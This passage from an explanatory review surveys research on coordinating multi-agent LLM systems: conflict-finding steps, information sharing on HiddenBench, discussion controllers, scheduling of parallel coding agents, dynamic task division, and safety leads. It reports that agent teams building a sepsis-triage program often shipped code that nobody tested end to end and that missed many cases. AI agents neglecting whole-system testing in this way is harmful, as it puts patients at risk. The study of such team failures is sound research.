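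Letting the step ask questions can help it find facts missing from the reports. If one report mentions a new cache and another mentions a bulk update, the step can ask the second subagent whether the update clears the cache, or check the code, even if neither report shows a conflict. ExComm's module has tools for this, and Heng's results show how much depends on whether the tool can reach the missing fact. Asking questions makes the step slower and more expensive, and the reports must still contain enough to prompt the question.

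Listing the claims can itself lose information. Freeman and colleagues tried a method in which one model call extracts the facts from a request for a project plan and another writes the plan from them. The judge rated the result worse than a direct answer in 41 of 100 runs and better in 34. The extraction kept the named components but tended to drop requirements that applied to the whole project, such as monitoring, documentation and security, even though several parts depend on them.

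With the original request included as a checklist, the result was better than a direct answer in eight of ten runs. The prompt printed for the first version also contains the original request, so the change may have been smaller than described. Still, it seems wise to give the conflict-finding step the original task and the full reports, and to treat its list of claims as working notes.

The trials above tested the step under easier conditions than most real systems would provide. Heng's network check received every link that the agents had kept, and Freeman and colleagues' reconciler received four complete outputs and the original scenario, so neither had to work from a 100-token summary.

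### Open-ended questions about risk

None of these trials compares the same system with and without the step on an open-ended question, such as what could go wrong if a company buys one of its suppliers, though such a trial may exist elsewhere. Questions like this have no fixed rule for recognising a conflict and no list of correct answers. The nearest is the incident report trial, which had a known set of symptoms and a judge that didn't count conflicts.

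In a fair trial, both versions would get the same number of tokens, with the comparison version using them for a general review of its draft. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra review rather than the search for conflicts. Specialists who didn't know which version they were reading would then have to decide which of the listed conflicts were real. A longer list isn't necessarily better, as with lists of hazards from STPA. Freeman and colleagues' self-critique prompt, for example, requires exactly three flaws, so a model that follows it will list three even if the draft has only one.

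False alarms matter more when real conflicts are rarer. As a made-up example, suppose one report in 20 contains a serious interaction, and the step catches 80% of them but also lists two harmless "conflicts" in every report. The reader would have to dismiss 50 false alarms for each real conflict found. That effort could be worthwhile for an aircraft but not for a weekly market summary.

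## Trials of changes made before the parts are combined

Developers can intervene while the agents are working by changing what the agents tell one another, how they divide the task, or who is responsible for the whole. A check on the finished reports can't draw on facts missing from them, and it comes too late to prevent wasted work.

### Getting facts into the discussion

Agents in HiddenBench usually chose correctly when Li and colleagues forced them all to disclose everything they knew. The researchers also tried two milder changes on the same 18 tasks. In one, an extra agent acted as a secretary and summarised what the others said in each round. In the other, the agents followed a short protocol. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason the current favourite might be wrong. Each then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty,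 and voted.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Short protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Full disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail because they don't share facts, not because they reason badly about them. This fits the GPT-4.1 results well, because a secretary, which can only repeat what someone has already said, helped GPT-4.1 much less than the protocol did. But Gemini did almost as well with a secretary as with the protocol, so its agents had probably mentioned many of the important facts and then given them too little weight.

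The gains would probably be smaller on typical HiddenBench tasks, since Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary discussion scored 55.0% on the full benchmark but only 17.3% on these 18 tasks. The protocol also suits agents that have few facts. In the evacuation task, each agent has eight facts, one of which the other agents lack. An agent that shares four facts at random will include that one half the time. If it had 50 facts, it would include that one only 8% of the time.

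Just telling agents to share information is less effective. On the three tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored 23.3% after ordinary discussion, it scored 36.7% when the prompt warned that agents might have different information and 46.7% when the prompt told them to share everything. With all the facts, it scored 73.3%. Accuracy fell to 13.3% when the discussion was extended from 15 rounds to 20.

The effect of a dissenting agent depended on the model. Instructing one of four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score on three tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%, but adding a second dissenter lowered it to 34.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single dissenter cut accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Criticism can break up correct agreements as well as premature ones.

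### Choosing who speaks next

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, used a controller to run the discussion. Before each turn, every agent gives a probability for each possible answer. From these and the transcript, the controller estimates how much the agents disagree and whether the last message added anything new. The simplest version then follows fixed rules:

- If the group is confident but has little new evidence, the controller asks the agent who disagrees most to challenge the leading answer.
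- If the agents disagree strongly, it asks that same agent to explain the disagreement.
- Otherwise, it asks the agent who has spoken least for facts.

Averaged over 12 models, this version chose correctly on 83% of HiddenBench tasks, compared with 26% when agents took turns. Agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them averaged about 70%. Much of the gap between 70% and 83% comes from small models that did badly even with every fact, so it doesn't show that dividing the facts helps a strong model. Qwen3-4B rose from 37% with all the facts to 73% with this version, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose only from 95% to 100%.

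Consilience can require a lot of computation. Before sending a request, the system tries every possible request on a copy of the discussion, and it replaces the controller's choice if that choice does too much worse than the best one. With four agents and four possible requests, this takes four trial messages and 16 new sets of probabilities per turn. Without this step, the rule-based version still averaged about 82% on the same models, though perhaps not on exactly the same tasks. The step's statistical guarantee is only that the controller's request will usually be close to the best available by the system's own measure of the discussion, so the final answer can still be wrong.

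Babu and colleagues removed one type of request at a time and found that accuracy fell most when they removed requests that prompt quiet agents to contribute. Removing challenges had only a modest effect. For this kind of task, asking for missing facts therefore seems more useful than asking for criticism.

### Scheduling the work in advance

When agents edit code at the same time, even an accurate message can arrive too late. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) introduced NP-Bench to compare three arrangements on the same tasks. The agents either work without coordination, get a warning after another agent edits a relevant file, or follow a schedule made before any of them starts.

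To make the schedule, a planning program needs a list of the files each task will change and the interfaces it relies on. It then works as follows:

1. If two tasks would change the same file, one keeps the file and the other agent has to put its code elsewhere.
2. If one task changes an interface that another relies on, the planner merges the change first and tells the other agent what the new interface will look like.
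3. Tasks that change separate files can run in parallel.

In the main test with real agents, one agent replaces the invoice field `amount`, in dollars, with `amountCents`, in whole cents. Another agent, working from the old code, writes a function that totals the invoices. The two changes merge without a textual conflict, but the total is wrong unless the second agent uses the new field.

| Test | No coordination | Warning | Schedule |
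|---|---|---|---|
| Nine simulated scenarios | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Invoice task, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Invoice task, GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Invoice task, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In the simulations, warnings worked as well as the schedule when one task followed another, because they arrived before the second agent had written its code. When the tasks ran at the same time, warnings worked no better than using neither warnings nor the schedule. On unrelated tasks, all three arrangements succeeded.

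The comparison on the invoice task is less fair because the warning said only that a teammate might be editing a file, while the schedule gave the exact new field. The schedule may have worked better because it was more specific, not because it came earlier. In STALE, exact messages rescued most runs without a schedule. Muku suggests testing a detailed but late warning, which would separate the two explanations.

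A more serious limit is that Muku wrote the lists of files and interfaces by hand, and the planner can prevent only the conflicts that follow from those lists. If the price cache and the bulk update both belonged in one file, the planner would detect the overlap and have one agent put its function in a new file. The changes would no longer cause a merge conflict, but the bulk update would still skip the cache unless someone had listed the dependency between them.

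*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) proposes a way to handle changes that an agent can't be sure of beforehand. Each agent declares the changes it will make and those it might make, and gets permission for the definite ones at the start. When it first tries to make a possible change, a program checks that change against the other agents' current permissions and allows or blocks it.

This is still mainly a design. Nikolaev tried it on six pairs of tasks from CooperBench. A strict version, which treated every possible change as definite, passed all six, but only because it made the agents in every pair work one after the other. The flexible version let three pairs run in parallel and passed three. Simply running the agents in sequence every time passed four, so the strict version's two extra passes may well be luck. Nikolaev doesn't conclude from so few pairs that any version is better than another,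 and plans a test with 30 pairs and three runs of each.

### Dividing the work as it proceeds

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid fixing the division at the start. They represent a task as a network of steps, with a link wherever a later step needs the result of an earlier one. A *bridge edge* is a link whose removal would cut the network in two. It is a good place for a handoff because nothing else connects the two sides.

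The full network is visible only after the task is finished, so their system, SAIGE, has to predict the bridge edges as it works. If it expects only one later step to need the current result, and that link looks like a bridge, it starts a subagent for the work on the other side. Agents can also look up one another's results when they need them. The scores below are for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Three other multi-agent systems | SAIGE |
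|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo Bench (writing whole code repositories) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

SAIGE did better than a single agent on research and everyday tasks, and about as well on code, where the other systems did worse. Results with GPT-5.6 Luna were similar. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of coding tasks, whose steps tend to depend on many earlier steps and leave few bridge edges.

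Gradually dividing the work contributed less than these scores suggest. A version that fixed its division before starting scored 68.9 on everyday tasks and 55.0 on research. Removing the agents' ability to look up results lowered the scores more, to 66.2 and 53.5. The best arrangement in the legal document experiment also let the lead agent go back to the sources. Being able to fetch a missing fact may matter more than dividing the task correctly the first time.

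SAIGE's predictions are far from perfect, with an F1 score of 0.66 on everyday tasks. Yuan and colleagues describe an example in which agents had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. The program's build settings depended on the simulator's memory layout, but the predicted network left out that link. As a result, one agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem, while another kept rebuilding and testing the program.

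### Making one agent responsible for the whole

Agents may also miss an interaction because none of them is assigned to look for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. In its main task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It can't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set have sepsis, and catching 95% of them means treating at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

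The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager divided the program among eight coders. In the first task, the safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. Teams running Claude Mythos Preview scored 59 points lower than a single agent, and teams running Opus 4.7 scored 36 points lower, but with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was only about 1 point. In the second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will do on another.

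To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' logs and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix this. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so the behaviours statistically account for 84% of it. The researchers call the cause *diffusion of responsibility*, a psychology term for when each person in a group leaves it to someone else to act.

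This analysis can't prove the cause, because the researchers observed who tested the program but didn't control it. The model that labelled the logs also had access to each run's result, though it had to support its labels with quotations. On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance.

The trials of remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled which team got which instructions. They tried assigning each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None reliably closed the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues did not trace the cause, but one likely reason is that each review covered one coder's work, so a reviewer could approve it even if no one had run the finished program.

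Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety also failed to close the gap on the sepsis task. Making one coder the *safety lead*, with authority to change any file, worked much better. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, since the instructions were similar and the main difference was how many agents shared the job.

The researchers also had the manager write a safety specification for all the coders before dividing the work. The table shows the average change in the safety score, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary team:

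| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead seems to work by getting someone to test the whole program and fix what is wrong. The specification didn't make agents test more often, so it probably made each coder more cautious. On the recommender, the safety lead alone had almost no effect, and the two remedies together recovered about two-thirds of the gap.

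A higher safety score isn't always better, because catching more sepsis cases usually means treating more patients. On the sepsis task, teams with both remedies scored nearly 8 points above a single agent, so they may have become more cautious than the agent they were meant to match. Such caution wouldn't help with the price cache, where the coders need to find a specific error. The trials also used only versions of Claude.

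### What the remedies cost and require

| Remedy | Main cost | What someone must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Every agent has to read everyone's material | Nothing about the interaction |
| Short protocol | Three rounds of discussion | The decision the group has to make |
| Consilience | About 20 model calls per turn for four agents, plus scoring | The possible answers |
| Schedule | Some agents have to wait or work elsewhere | The files and interfaces each task involves |
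| SAIGE | On research tasks, 20 million output tokens against 7 million for a single agent | Little at the start, but it must predict dependencies as it works |
| Safety lead | Part of one agent's time | A requirement that the whole must meet |

Full disclosure requires the least foresight, but it gives up the small contexts that splitting provides. It makes sense when each agent has a dozen facts, but much less when each has read a hundred pages. The schedule takes little compute but requires the most foresight.

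A safety lead needs less specific knowledge. On the sepsis task, the lead had to know that the program should catch nearly all cases, but not which module would make it miss them. An agent responsible for ensuring that every lookup returns the current price could likewise find the bulk-update error by testing the merged program, even if nobody had foreseen it. This works only if someone states the requirement and there is a way to test it. The sepsis lead could run the program on 400 labelled patient records.

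For open-ended research, where no such test exists, the most practical combination is probably to ask each subagent for facts that could affect another subagent's part, keep the subagents available for questions, and make one agent responsible for connections between the parts. This would add little to the cost of a system that already has a lead agent. None of these trials measured how many interactions such a system would catch.
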